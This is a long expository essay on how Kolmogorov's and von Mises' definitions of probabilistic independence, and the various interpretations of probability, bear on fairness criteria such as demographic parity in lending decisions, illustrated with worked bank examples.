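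Those exceptions are unavoidable in his theory. If we change only f(0.9), setting it to 0.2, every average stays the same, so the new function is as good as the old one. We prefer f(b) = b because it fits what we know about coins or because it is continuous, but neither reason comes from the probability measure.

Borel's paradox shows how much can depend on such choices. Suppose we pick a point at random from the surface of a globe, learn that it lies on a certain circle through both poles, and want the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator. If we approximate the circle by thinner and thinner strips of constant width, the answer is 1/3, because a third of the circle's length is there. If we use thinner and thinner wedges between lines of longitude, which are widest at the equator, the answer is 1/2. Kolmogorov concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated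 event of probability zero. We have to say which variable's value we have learned. *Conditioning using conditional expectations* also defends this approach and uses it to calculate the probabilities in Borel's example.

A bank could run into the same difficulty if it wanted to know its approval rate for couples whose two incomes are exactly equal. Suppose it approves 20% of such couples when each partner earns about £20,000 and 80% when each earns about £80,000, and that a gap of any given small size in pounds is equally common at both levels. If the bank counts couples whose incomes are within £200 of each other, the two groups get equal weight and the rate is 50%. If it counts couples whose incomes are within 1% of each other, the margin is £200 for the poorer couples and £800 for the richer ones, so the richer couples get four times the weight and the rate is 68%. The two rates still differ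 by this much when the margins are made narrower.

### Approving everyone, and groups that have no probability

Fitelson and Hájek don't discuss fairness, but their argument has consequences for it. A bank that approves everybody satisfies demographic parity, because an event of probability one is independent of every attribute. It also satisfies equalised odds, since the true positive rate and the false positive rate are 100% in every group. This seems reasonable, as nobody can complain that the bank approved someone else instead.

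But the same bank usually violates sufficiency. If all 1,000 applicants in the earlier example get a loan, 50% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 25% in group B. Sufficiency therefore holds only if the two groups have equal repayment rates overall. Its requirement about refused applicants doesn't apply, because there are none. If the bank refuses everybody, only that requirement applies, and sufficiency again holds only if the groups would repay at equal rates.

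If a bank approves some people and refuses others, its decisions cannot be independent of every grouping, because the people it approved are themselves a group. Derr and Williamson make the corresponding point that only trivial infinite sequences, such as all zeros or all ones, are independent of all the others.

The case of probability zero is more worrying. If P gives a group probability zero, a bank can refuse every member of it and still satisfy the product formula. When P is a share of this year's applicants, the bank has refused nobody in the group because none of them applied, though some may have stayed away because they expected to be refused. When P is a hypothetical distribution, whoever built the model may have left the group out even though real members of it are applying for loans. In von Mises' theory, a group can even have infinitely many members and a limiting share of zero,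 and Derr and Williamson assume a positive share when they derive his condition from the product formula. Comparing approval rates is a little better than using the formula, because the group's rate comes out as 0/0 and an auditor can at least see that something is missing. A group that is merely small has a positive share, and the problem there is too little evidence.

Conditional criteria can fail in this way even when every group is large. Fitelson and Hájek consider a coin whose bias is known to be at least, say, 0.6, so that heads has probability 0.8. If we then learn that the bias is also at most 0.6, it must be exactly 0.6, and the probability of heads falls to that value. The product formula for conditional independence still holds, because the two ranges overlap only at a point. Equalised odds can fail in the same way. If every applicant in group B would repay, the group has no false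 positive rate, and the formula places no limit on how the bank would treat a defaulter from group B.

### Exact age

With a continuous attribute such as exact age, every value has probability zero. Demographic parity would naturally mean that the approval rate is the same at every age, but Kolmogorov's theory can require this only at almost every age. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, apply the same qualification to the average prediction at each value of an attribute. A bank could therefore satisfy the criterion while refusing everyone born at one particular instant, but this matters little in practice because it would affect no measurable share of applicants.

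The bigger difficulty is estimating the rate at an exact age. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) points out that the data contain at most one person for each exact value. Researchers therefore have to pool people of different ages, or measure something other than the rate at each age.

The methods can disagree. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants in their twenties, thirties, forties and fifties. It approves 80% of applicants in their twenties and fifties and 20% of those in their thirties and forties, and the approval rate doesn't vary with age within each decade.

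The simplest method is to sort people into age bands. With one band from 20 to 39 and another from 40 to 59, the approval rate is 50% in both, so the bank looks fair. If the cuts are at 30 and 50 instead, the rates are 80%, 20% and 80%. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, object that bands impose arbitrary thresholds and discard detail and the natural order of ages. Finer bands help if there are enough data. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) uses 50 bands, each with the same number of people.

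Kernel smoothing avoids fixed age bands by estimating the rate at age 40 from everyone near 40, giving more weight to those closest in age. This assumes that the bank treats people of nearly the same age in nearly the same way, and someone still has to choose how close in age counts as near. Kong and colleagues describe a measure called generalised demographic parity, which researchers can estimate with kernel smoothing. It is the average, over the people in the data, of the distance between the mean prediction at their age and the overall mean. For our bank it is 0.3, since every decade is 30 percentage points away from the overall rate of 50%. But the average can be small even when a few people are treated severely. If a bank refused everyone in an age group that made up 1% of applicants and approved half of everyone else, the measure would be only about 0.01.

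Smoothing also becomes impractical with many attributes. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculate that a standard version would need about 3.6 trillion grid points for data with ten continuous attributes. They instead train a neural network to estimate the average prediction from the attributes, and penalise the main model for the variance of that average. This penalty pushes the averages to be equal. Equal averages mean full independence for yes-or-no decisions, but not for prices or scores, because their spread could still vary with age.

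Other researchers measure dependence directly. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, use maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any transformations of the two variables can produce. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) recommends it because it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. At our bank, the ordinary correlation between age and approval is zero because the effects of being young and being old cancel out, but the maximal correlation is 0.6. Maximal correlation is hard to compute from data, so Grari and colleagues approximate it with neural networks. For equalised odds, *FairReweighing* (2025) also uses a statistical model to approximate how far decisions depend on a continuous attribute given the true outcome.

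Ferrara and colleagues study rankings, and their fairness criterion doesn't require independence. They compare people in pairs, counting how often the older person ranks above the younger and how often below. A ranking is fair if the two counts are equal, which means that its Kendall correlation with age is zero. This criterion uses no age bands or conditional distributions, so events of probability zero never come up. But it is much weaker than independence. A ranking could pass with everyone in their twenties and fifties evenly mixed at the top, and everyone in their thirties and forties evenly mixed at the bottom.

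## How did von Mises define independence through repeated observations?

Kolmogorov takes a probability measure as given and defines independence in terms of it. Richard von Mises, who first published his theory in 1919, started with observations instead. He imagined a long series of them, such as the tosses of a coin, and defined both probability and independence by counting within the series. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941), he explained that his theory describes only things that happen repeatedly or in large numbers, such as games of chance and deaths in a population. He declined to apply it to the question of whether Napoleon existed, because that question doesn't belong to any series of similar observations.

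### Collectives

Suppose we record a coin's tosses as x(1), x(2), x(3) and so on, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Von Mises assumed that the sequence never ends. To the objection that real sequences do end, he replied that geometry works with infinite straight lines even though real lines end too. Philosophers have other objections to limiting frequencies, but we can follow the mathematics without settling them.

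Von Mises called such a sequence a collective if it meets two conditions. First, the share of ones must approach a limit, p:

[x(1) + … + x(n)] / n → p as n grows.

Second, the share must approach the same limit among the tosses picked out by any admissible selection rule. We can write a selection rule as another sequence of zeros and ones, s(1), s(2) and so on, which contains infinitely many ones and picks the tosses where s(i) = 1. The condition is then

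[x(1)s(1) + … + x(n)s(n)] / [s(1) + … + s(n)] → p.

If both conditions hold, p is the probability of heads in that collective.

Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, show why the first condition is not enough. In the sequence 101010…, half the terms are ones, but nobody would believe it came from tossing a coin. The second condition excludes it, because a rule that selects every other term, starting with the first, yields only ones.

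A selection rule is in effect a gambling system for choosing which tosses to bet on, and the second condition means that no such system will improve the gambler's success rate in the long run. Church (1940), in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, gives the examples of betting on every seventh toss and betting after four tails in a row. The chapter *Roots of Randomness* includes Joseph Doob's example of betting only on tosses whose number is prime. It also reports that von Mises compared the ban on gambling systems to the conservation of energy. Both are claims that something is impossible, and the evidence for both comes from experience. Van Lambalgen (1987), in *Random Sequences*, defends von Mises against most of his critics.

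For von Mises, a selection rule may use a toss's number and the results of earlier tosses, but not the result of the toss itself. Derr and Williamson simplify this by requiring the rule to be a fixed sequence, chosen in advance, and they acknowledge that the difference is substantial. A coin that lands the same way as the previous toss 90% of the time still lands heads half the time in the long run, and a gambler who must choose her tosses in advance will almost certainly win half her bets. But if she can wait for a head and then bet on another, she will win 90% of those bets. The simplified rules miss this pattern, but they are enough for Derr and Williamson's purpose, which is to let selection rules represent groups of people.

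In von Mises' theory, a probability always belongs to a particular collective. In van Lambalgen's example, we can speak of the frequency of death at 40 among female heavy smokers, among sports car drivers, or in some other collective Rachel belongs to, but not of the probability that Rachel herself will die at 40. We must therefore say whether we mean the applicants to one branch of a bank or to the whole bank, although the theory doesn't tell us which to choose.

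### Independence within one sequence and between two

In Kolmogorov's theory, we have to assume that successive tosses of a coin are independent. In von Mises' theory, we can prove it. Divide the tosses of a collective into pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. Among the first m pairs, let Y be the number that start with heads. The share of pairs with two heads is then

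(Y / m) × (the share of those Y pairs whose second toss is also heads).

The first factor approaches p, because picking the odd-numbered tosses is an admissible selection. The second also approaches p, because we may pick the even-numbered tosses that come straight after a head. So two heads have probability p × p, and three heads in a row similarly have probability p³. A player who wins 60% of single games will therefore win 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of best-of-three matches.

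There is no such proof for two different coins, because somebody might have connected them with a string or a magnet. Von Mises therefore needed a definition. Let y(1), y(2) and so on be the tosses of the second coin, made at the same times as those of the first. In Derr and Williamson's version, x is independent of y if

(number of i ≤ n with x(i) = 1 and y(i) = 1) / (number of i ≤ n with y(i) = 1)

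approaches the same limit as

(number of i ≤ n with x(i) = 1) / n.

The second coin acts as a selection rule for the first. We keep only the tosses of the first coin where the second lands heads. For the coins to be independent, the first coin's frequency of heads must stay the same in this selection. Whether it does is a fact about the coins, so we must either assume it or check the record of tosses.

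Van Lambalgen describes a stricter version of the definition, in which the frequency must also stay the same under further selections. Suppose the second coin always copies the first on odd-numbered tosses and always lands the opposite way on even-numbered ones. The first coin lands heads on half the tosses where the second does, so they are independent under the simple formula. But if we first pick out the odd-numbered tosses, the two coins always agree, so they correctly fail the stricter test.

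The two bank branches described earlier behave like these coins. Parity held for the bank as a whole only because one branch favoured group A by as much as the other favoured group B. If applicants went alternately to the two branches, the bank would pass the simple version of von Mises' test, the one that corresponds to the product formula, but fail the strict version.

### Independence without chance

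Since the simple definition only involves counting, it also applies to sequences that have nothing to do with chance. The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, if there is one, of its share of the numbers from 1 to n as n grows. Multiples of 3 have density 1/3, even numbers have density 1/2, and numbers that are both, the multiples of 6, have density 1/6. Multiples of 3 therefore make up 1/3 of the even numbers, the same share as among all whole numbers, so the two properties are independent. Among the first 1,000 numbers, 333 are multiples of 3, 500 are even and 166 are both, so multiples of 3 make up 33.3% of all the numbers and 33.2% of the even ones.

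Multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are not independent. A quarter of all whole numbers are multiples of 4, but half of the multiples of 6 are (12, 24, 36 and so on). In general, multiples of a and multiples of b are independent exactly when a and b have no common factor above 1.

Von Mises would not have called the multiples of 3 a collective, because written as a sequence they are 001001001…, and anyone who bets on a 1 at every third term will always win. Derr and Williamson define a collective relative to a chosen set of rules, so the sequence is a collective if the only rule is "pick the even numbers", but not if the rules include "pick every third number". Independence here means that selecting terms by one pattern doesn't change the long-run frequency of the other. Neither pattern has to be random, and the two can be connected.

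### The link to the product formula

Natural density is finitely additive, which means that, like a probability measure, it adds up over finitely many sets that do not overlap. But it doesn't satisfy Kolmogorov's sixth axiom, which extends addition to infinite sequences of non-overlapping events. Each natural number has density 0, yet the set of all natural numbers has density 1. Derr and Williamson therefore restate the product formula for finitely additive functions and prove two theorems that link it to von Mises' condition.

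Let X be the set of positions where x(i) = 1 and S the set where s(i) = 1. d denotes density. Xₙ, Sₙ and (X∩S)ₙ are the numbers of members each set has among the first n positions. X has a density in both theorems. X and S count as independent if X∩S has a density and d(X∩S) = d(X)d(S).

**Theorem 1.** If s is an admissible selection rule for x, and S has a density, then X and S are independent.

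The proof splits one fraction into two:

(X∩S)ₙ / n = [(X∩S)ₙ / Sₙ] × [Sₙ / n].

The first factor is the frequency of ones among the selected terms, which approaches d(X) because s is admissible. The second approaches d(S). The left side therefore approaches d(X)d(S).

**Theorem 2.** If X and S are independent, and d(S) is greater than zero, then s is an admissible selection rule for x.

This time we divide:

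(X∩S)ₙ / Sₙ = [(X∩S)ₙ / n] / [Sₙ / n].

The right side approaches d(X)d(S) / d(S), which is d(X). The condition d(S) > 0 makes the division possible and ensures that s picks infinitely many terms.

The theorems matter for Derr and Williamson's proposal because, if every group has a settled, positive share of the applicants, someone who prefers von Mises' account can keep using the product formula and interpret it in terms of frequencies. But in these ordinary cases they also won't find any unfairness that the product formula misses, unless they use the stricter version of von Mises' definition.

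### Where the definitions part

Theorem 2 does not cover groups of density zero. Suppose a bank numbers its applicants and refuses everyone whose number is a perfect square, but approves every second person among the rest. There are only 100 squares up to 10,000 and 1,000 up to a million, so their share shrinks towards zero and the overall approval rate approaches 1/2. The product formula holds, because the approved squares have density 0 and 1/2 × 0 = 0. But the approval rate among the squares is 0, not 1/2, so von Mises' condition fails. His definition is clearly better here, since the bank has refused infinitely many people for belonging to a group.

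Von Mises accepted that something with probability zero could happen infinitely often, whereas the logician Per Martin-Löf, whom van Lambalgen quotes, thought that such an event should be impossible. On von Mises's view, independence can hold in only one direction. Being a square is independent of approval, because squares have density 0 among both the approved applicants and all applicants, but approval is not independent of being a square. When both densities are positive, the two theorems imply that independence in one direction guarantees it in the other, because the product formula is symmetric.

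An empty group always satisfies the product formula, but it can fail Derr and Williamson's version of von Mises' definition, which counts 0/0 as 0. If a bank approves half its applicants, for example, approval is not independent of membership in a group with no members. This is only a convention, and nothing of ethical interest depends on it.

A different problem arises when two sets have densities but their overlap has none. Let E be the even numbers. Let T contain the even numbers in the blocks that run from 4ᵏ up to, but not including, 2 × 4ᵏ, which are 1, 4–7, 16–31, 64–127 and so on. Outside these blocks, T contains the odd numbers. T always takes one of each pair of neighbours, so its density is 1/2, the same as that of E. But its share of the even numbers never settles:

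| Numbers up to | Even numbers | Even numbers in T | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 63 | 42 | 67% |
| 255 | 127 | 42 | 33% |
| 511 | 255 | 170 | 67% |
| 1,023 | 511 | 170 | 33% |

Suppose women have even numbers, men have odd numbers, and T is the set of approved applicants. Half of all applicants are women, and the bank approves half of all applicants, but it favours women for a while, then men for longer, then women for longer still. The share of women approved so far keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, and each swing takes about twice as long as the one before, so women have no long-run approval rate. This cannot happen in Kolmogorov's theory, because his axioms guarantee that the overlap of two events is also an event and has a probability, whereas with densities we have to check that the overlap has a density.

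Theorem 1's condition that S has a density is also necessary. Suppose S contains every number in the same blocks, both odd and even. Half the numbers in S are even, so selecting S doesn't change the frequency of even numbers, and von Mises' condition holds. But the share of all numbers that belong to S swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so d(S) doesn't exist and the product formula can't be applied. A group could be like this if its members applied in longer and longer waves. Its approval rate could still settle, and an auditor could reasonably compare that rate with everyone else's.

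### Do collectives exist?

The second condition for a collective depends on which selection rules are admissible, and von Mises had trouble specifying them exactly. The mathematician Erich Kamke objected that if all selections are admissible, there are no interesting collectives. In any sequence where the frequency of ones approaches 1/2, the positions of the ones form a set of whole numbers, and every set of whole numbers defines a selection. Selecting the terms at those positions gives 1111…, in which the frequency of ones is 1 rather than 1/2, so the original sequence fails the second condition. The same argument works for every limit except 0 and 1.

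Restricting a rule to earlier results doesn't help. Church points out that for any sequence, some mathematical function of the position's number alone happens to give the right answer at every position.

Von Mises replied that Kamke's selection is not admissible, because it uses the results it is selecting. Van Lambalgen agrees and thinks Kamke missed the point. Whether a selection is admissible depends both on the set of positions and on how the selection relates to the sequence, or to the process that produced it. A gambler who bets on tosses 2, 3 and 7 because she likes those numbers is doing something different from one who bets on them because she has seen the results, though the positions are the same. This is plausible, but it leaves "admissible", the key term in the theory, without a mathematical definition.

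Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed allowing only rules that wait for a fixed pattern, such as betting after every 011. It is easy to write down a sequence that passes all such tests, for example by joining all strings of zeros and ones in order, first 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so on. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, von Mises was not satisfied, because he did not consider a predictable sequence random.

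Abraham Wald found a solution that satisfied von Mises. When Popper presented his ideas to a mathematical seminar in Vienna in February 1935, Wald immediately responded with his own proposal. He showed that for any countable set of rules, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for any p from 0 to 1, there are sequences that have limiting frequency p and keep it under every rule in the set. There are as many such sequences as points on a line.

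We can see why with a fair coin, using a later proof that van Lambalgen describes. If we toss the coin forever and use a rule to select tosses, the selected tosses are also fair. If there are infinitely many of them, the probability that their frequency of heads fails to approach 1/2 is zero. A countable set of rules gives a countable list of possible failures, each with probability zero, so by Kolmogorov's sixth axiom the probability that at least one of them happens is also zero. Almost every sequence therefore passes all the tests, which means that such a sequence exists. If we allow every possible rule, there are too many for the axiom to apply, and Kamke's argument shows that every sequence with a limiting frequency of heads strictly between 0 and 1 fails at least one test.

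This proof relies on the axiom that von Mises' own probabilities do not obey, but he could accept that it shows collectives exist without treating its measure as a probability. By this time he had also weakened his second condition, assuming only that the collective survives the selections needed for the problem at hand. He argued that these selections are always at most countable. Doob (1937), in *Shorter Notices*, agreed that this produces no contradictions but thought it a weak defence, because a mathematician who believes that the subject is more than a game like chess will want further justification for the rules.

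Church tried to supply one by saying which countable set to use. He argued that a system is useless to a roulette player if she can't calculate when to bet, so he admitted only rules that a machine could compute. Each program is a finite text, so the programs form a countable set, and Wald's theorem proves that sequences random in this sense exist. Unless p is 0 or 1, no program can produce such a sequence, because a program that did could also pick out its ones. Church admitted that it was awkward for elementary questions about coin tossing to depend on this kind of existence proof.

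Van Lambalgen objects that Church's rules leave out the selections that matter for independence. Picking the tosses of one coin on which a second coin lands heads doesn't follow a computable rule, at least if the second coin is random too. A sequence can therefore pass all of Church's tests and still depend completely on another sequence. The list of a bank's female applicants doesn't come from a formula either. For fairness, von Mises' modest approach is more useful than Church's because it lets us name the groups we care about and ask whether the frequency is the same in each. A finite list of groups raises no problem of consistency.

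### Ville's theorem

In the late 1930s the French mathematician Jean Ville found a different weakness. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) gives a simple version of his result. For any countable family of selection rules, there is a sequence in which the frequency of ones approaches 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence the rules select, yet no initial segment contains more ones than zeros. The paper adds that Wald's construction could have produced such a sequence with little extra work.

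For a fair coin, the probability that heads never gets ahead of tails is about 8% over 100 tosses, 0.8% over 10,000, and zero over an endless series. So some sequences pass all the tests in the family but lack a property that fair coin tosses have with probability one.

Ville's theorem covers families that include the rule of selecting the term after every tie between zeros and ones. In such a sequence, a zero must follow every tie, so if there were infinitely many ties, this rule would select only zeros and the sequence would fail the second condition. The sequence meets the condition because it has only finitely many ties, and the condition does not apply to a rule that selects only finitely many terms. The same reasoning applies to the rules that select the term after the zeros are ahead by one, by two, and so on. If the family includes all of these rules, then for any given number, the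 lead of the zeros must eventually stay above it.

A gambler could then make unlimited money by staking £1 on zero every time at even odds. She would never fall below her starting capital, and her winnings would equal the lead of zeros over ones, which grows without limit. If the lead is 100 after 10,000 tosses and 1,000 after a million, her profit per toss falls from a penny to a tenth of a penny, and the frequency of zeros still approaches 1/2. Von Mises had assumed that a gambler could make unlimited money only by finding a selection with a different frequency, and Ville showed that he was wrong. Ville proposed instead that a sequence is random, relative to a set of betting strategies, if none of them makes unlimited money without risking debt. He called the record of such a gambler's capital a martingale. According to Derr and Williamson, he showed that a betting strategy can replace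 any of von Mises' sets of rules, but not the other way round.

Maurice Fréchet presented Ville's result as an objection to von Mises at a 1937 conference in Geneva, after which most mathematicians preferred Kolmogorov's axioms. Von Mises answered that he accepted the theorem but did not see it as an objection. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* notes that the theorem's force against his programme is still debated.

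Ville's theorem shows that limiting frequencies, even together with any countable set of selection rules, do not capture everything we expect of a random sequence. It doesn't show that collectives are contradictory or that most of them are lopsided. By the coin-tossing argument for Wald's theorem, almost every sequence passes the tests and also has the ordinary swings. Von Mises can still derive the laws about such swings for long finite series, and van Lambalgen points out that Kolmogorov himself considered only the finite form of one such law meaningful.

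Von Mises' definition of independence is unaffected by this, because it compares only the two limits, not how each frequency approaches its limit. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants in the long run, but after any large number n of women have applied, it has approved about √n fewer than half of them. It has then approved 40 of the first 100 women, 4,900 of the first 10,000 and 499,000 of the first million. The women's approval rate approaches 50%, so the decisions are independent of sex by von Mises' definition, even though the rate stays below 50% and the number of missing approvals grows without limit.

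## Which interpretation of probability could give independence a meaning in the world?

Von Mises' definition of independence compares limiting frequencies, so it describes the world only if such limits do. Many philosophers doubt that they do, and probability has other interpretations. Suppose a lender reports that its approvals are independent of group. The report makes a different claim under each of four common interpretations:

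| What P measures | What the lender is claiming | Who could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting frequency | If applications went on forever, the approval rate in each group would settle at the overall rate | Strictly speaking, nobody |
| Proportion in a finite population | Among these particular applicants, every group has the same approval rate | Anyone with the records |
| Propensity | Belonging to a group makes no difference to how strongly the lending process tends towards approval | Someone who can experiment on the process |
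| Degree of belief | A certain person would not change her forecast of a decision on learning the applicant's group | That person, or someone who offers her bets |

### Endless sequences

No finite record can contradict a claim about limits, because a limit does not depend on how a sequence begins. A lender that has so far approved 60% of group A and 10% of group B could still approve both at the same rate from tomorrow onwards, and their limiting approval rates would then be equal. Kolmogorov's Principle A lets a long record count as evidence, but it concerns large finite numbers rather than limits. The statistician Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, says that even the existence of a limit must be assumed, though the assumption gets some support from how frequencies settle down in real repeated trials.

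No lender has endless applicants, so the claim must be about what would happen if one did. Alan Hájek calls this view hypothetical frequentism, and in 2009 he published fifteen arguments against it. According to *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger 2022), Hájek thinks the view commits its defenders to bizarre claims about infinite sequences, which no evidence could support. We would have to imagine a lender with an endless supply of people and money, and it is hard to say how that lender would behave.

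Hájek also argues that reordering an infinite sequence can change its relative frequencies, which can't happen with a finite one. Suppose that women's applications alternate forever between approval and refusal, and that men's do too. Both approval rates are 1/2. If we list the same women in a different order, repeating two approved and then one refused, their approval rate becomes 2/3. The list never runs out of approved women, because there are infinitely many, and every refused woman still appears on it, only later. If we then keep the men in their old order and take women and men in turn, approval depends on sex, although the people and the decisions are the same.

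Coin tosses happen one after another, so von Mises could take their order for granted. Loan applications can also be ordered by date. But the adults of a country have no natural order. We could list them by age, surname or address, and we have no reason to prefer one of these lists over the others when defining a rate.

Frequentists often reply that physicists use infinite limits too. Steeger agrees, but follows the philosopher John Norton in distinguishing two uses of such limits. An idealisation is a separate system, possibly fictional, that resembles the real one. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. Suppose we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer cigar shape without making it any thicker. The ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, which is a good approximation for very long cigars. The infinitely long shape would be a cylinder.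 But if we had lengthened a cylinder of the same width instead, the ratio would have approached 2. The infinite cylinder therefore has no definite ratio, and studying it to learn about cigars could give the wrong answer.

Steeger proposes to treat frequencies in the same way. A probability is then a limiting value that approximates the relative frequency in an actual, finite group, within a tolerance that we choose. Hájek's reordering argument shows that infinite sequences are poor models of finite groups, but that is no objection to a view that doesn't use them as models. For a coin, 1/2 is accurate enough if the tolerance is 0.05. With a tolerance below 0.01 and about 250,000 tosses, we would have to allow for a slight bias, because coins land the same way up as they started about 51% of the time.

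This is a good defence of limits, but it changes the lender's claim, which is now that actual approval rates in the groups are close to a common value. The endless sequence is only a mathematical convenience. Steeger concedes that the choice of tolerance introduces a large subjective element. Steeger also drops von Mises' requirement that frequencies stay the same under selection rules, and requires only that they have limits. We can still define independence, because we can compare the frequency within a group with the overall frequency.

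### Counting actual people

P could instead be a share of some finite population, such as the 1,000 applicants in the loan example. Dawid calls this enumerative probability. Hájek calls it finite frequentism and gave fifteen arguments against it in *"Mises Redux" – Redux* (1997).

One of these arguments is that shares of finite groups are always ratios of whole numbers, whereas the mathematics of probability also allows irrational numbers, such as 1/π. Steeger quotes Hájek's verdict that finite frequentism is "good methodology, bad analysis". A related difficulty is easiest to see in small groups. A lender with seven applicants from one group and ten from another can give them exactly equal approval rates only by approving everybody or nobody.

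These arguments are stronger against a theory of probability than against a fairness criterion. Hájek wants an account that covers every use of the word "probability". A regulator who asks how a lender treated last year's applicants doesn't need irrational probabilities, and she can set a tolerance if exact equality is too strict. Her difficulty is that the claim covers only the people she has counted, so equal rates among 1,000 applicants imply nothing about the next one.

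### Is there a distribution behind the data?

Machine learning researchers usually draw conclusions about future applicants from past ones by assuming that a single true distribution generates both. Höltgen and Williamson (Derr's co-author) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026; preprint 2024) that no such distribution exists when the data are about people. They accept the assumption for gambling devices, whose behaviour is stable enough that extra information rarely helps a player.

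Höltgen and Williamson object to treating the true distribution as that of a whole population, such as everyone in the United States over 10 or 20 years, with our data as a sample from it, because the truth would then depend on whether we chose 10 years or 20. They trained models to predict incomes in the four largest American states, using either data from 2017 alone or data from 2014 to 2017, and compared the models' predictions for 2018. For their best-tuned type of model, about 10% of the predictions differed by 10% or more, although the two versions were about equally accurate.

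They also imagine a population in which only three people have a certain very high income and an otherwise excellent credit profile, and two of the three happen to default. If the population defines the true probabilities, the probability of default for such people is 2/3. No sensible lender would want to refuse loans on that basis. The number also wouldn't help with future decisions, because some of the three cases are already in the past and won't appear again as new data.

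The example is more relevant to risk scores for individuals than to fairness criteria. Demographic parity uses approval rates for whole groups, and one or two extra cases hardly change those. But the choice of years can change group rates too, as the number of applicants at each branch did in the two-branch example.

Höltgen and Williamson also think belief in a true distribution does harm. When critics attacked a model that the Austrian employment service had developed to help allocate job training, the service answered that the model's predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". This made the designers' choices sound like measurements. Belief in one true distribution also makes any adjustment for fairness look like a departure from the truth, but in practice many models usually have similar accuracy. In experiments by Höltgen and Nuria Oliver on three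 large datasets, leaving out the sensitive attribute reduced one measure of disparity between groups by 15% to 80%, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Höltgen and Williamson instead propose naming a finite population that includes the future people we care about, and counting the ways it could be split. Suppose 20 members of a group apply for loans, ten this year and ten next year, and the lender approves ten of the 20. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten people apply this year. In 98% of them, this year's ten include between three and seven of the approvals, so this year's approval rate is within 20 percentage points of the rate for both years together. This result requires only counting, not probabilities. They prove a similar result about learning by adapting a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik. If training sets are large and the models are not too flexible, then for all but a small share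 of the possible training sets, every model has about the same error rate on the training set as on the rest of the population.

The arithmetic can't show that the actual division between this year and next is an ordinary one, and it may well not be if the lender changes its policy in January. Höltgen and Williamson recognise that treating every division as equally probable is a further assumption. They want researchers to say explicitly why the people in the data should resemble the people a model will be used on. A lender can at least investigate that question, but it can't inspect a hypothetical distribution.

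### Tendencies in the lending process

Karl Popper proposed in 1959 that probabilities are propensities. A lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill whoever eats it, even if nobody ever does. In the same way, he thought, a coin has a certain tendency to land heads whenever somebody tosses it. On this reading, the lender's report means that belonging to a group does not physically alter the tendency of the lending process to produce an approval.

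An investigator could test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's stated group. At the bank with two branches, this could expose discrimination that does not show in the pooled approval rates. But the test does not check whether the product formula holds. A lender that looks only at income may treat both applications in every pair alike and still approve one group far more often because its members earn more.

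Paul Humphreys raised a more basic difficulty in the 1980s. A propensity is a cause's tendency to produce a later effect, but we can calculate conditional probabilities in either direction. Under Rule 2, the bank approves 300 people from group A and 140 from group B, so the probability that an approved applicant belongs to group A is 300/440, or 68%. This can't be the loan's propensity to put her in group A, because she was in her group before she applied.

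If the propensity for her to belong to group A instead stayed at 60% after the loan, the group's share of all applicants, it would contradict the probability calculus, which gives 68%. The fairness criterion would also be worthless. A loan can't change the past, and the product formula is symmetric, so every lender would satisfy demographic parity, whatever its approval rates.

Humphreys concluded that propensities do not obey Kolmogorov's rules. In *Probability, interpretations of* (1998), he rejects the common view that every interpretation must fit the same mathematical theory, and suggests that each subject matter should determine its own calculus. People who accept this can still describe a lender's tendencies, but they can't use the product formula to say when those tendencies are independent.

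Others keep the formula and change the account of propensity. Dawid mentions versions in which a propensity belongs to a long series of repetitions instead of a single event. The 68% is then the share of loans that would go to group A in a long run of applications, and the paradox disappears. But this again raises the question of what counts as repeating the same conditions.

Any version of the propensity interpretation also needs a process whose tendencies are reasonably stable. A lending program normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same file, so its propensity to approve that file is 0 or 1. Propensities between 0 and 1 have to come from whatever determines who applies and what their files contain, including wages, house prices, advertising and word of mouth about which banks to try. Höltgen and Williamson cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who observes that physicists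 have searched for quantities with stable relationships, while social scientists mostly study quantities that interest them or are easy to measure. She says that anyone who assumes a probability measure over such quantities needs "a lot of good arguments".

Höltgen and Williamson trained models on American income data from 2014 and found that they did worse in each later year. This is some evidence that social processes have no propensities, but it isn't proof, since a propensity could itself change over time. If it changes as fast as the data come in, though, nobody will be able to measure it.

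### Whose beliefs?

On the last interpretation, a probability is one person's degree of confidence, which the standard account measures by the odds at which she would bet. Unlike a frequency, this kind of probability makes sense for a single future applicant.

But a person's beliefs can satisfy independence simply because she is ignorant. A visitor who knows nothing about the lender might give every applicant an even chance of approval. Approval is then independent of group under her beliefs, even if the lender follows Rule 3, which approves group A far more often.

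The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 how beliefs can nevertheless be connected with frequencies. A person's beliefs about a series of events are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to her. For a series of coin tosses, she must give the sequence HHTTHTH the same probability as HTHHTHT and every other sequence of four heads and three tails. De Finetti proved that someone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of tosses bets exactly as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias p, and the tosses were independent given p. Her probability for any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is

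∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p), taken over p from 0 to 1,

where μ is a probability measure that represents her opinion about p. She is also certain that the frequency of heads will approach a limit.

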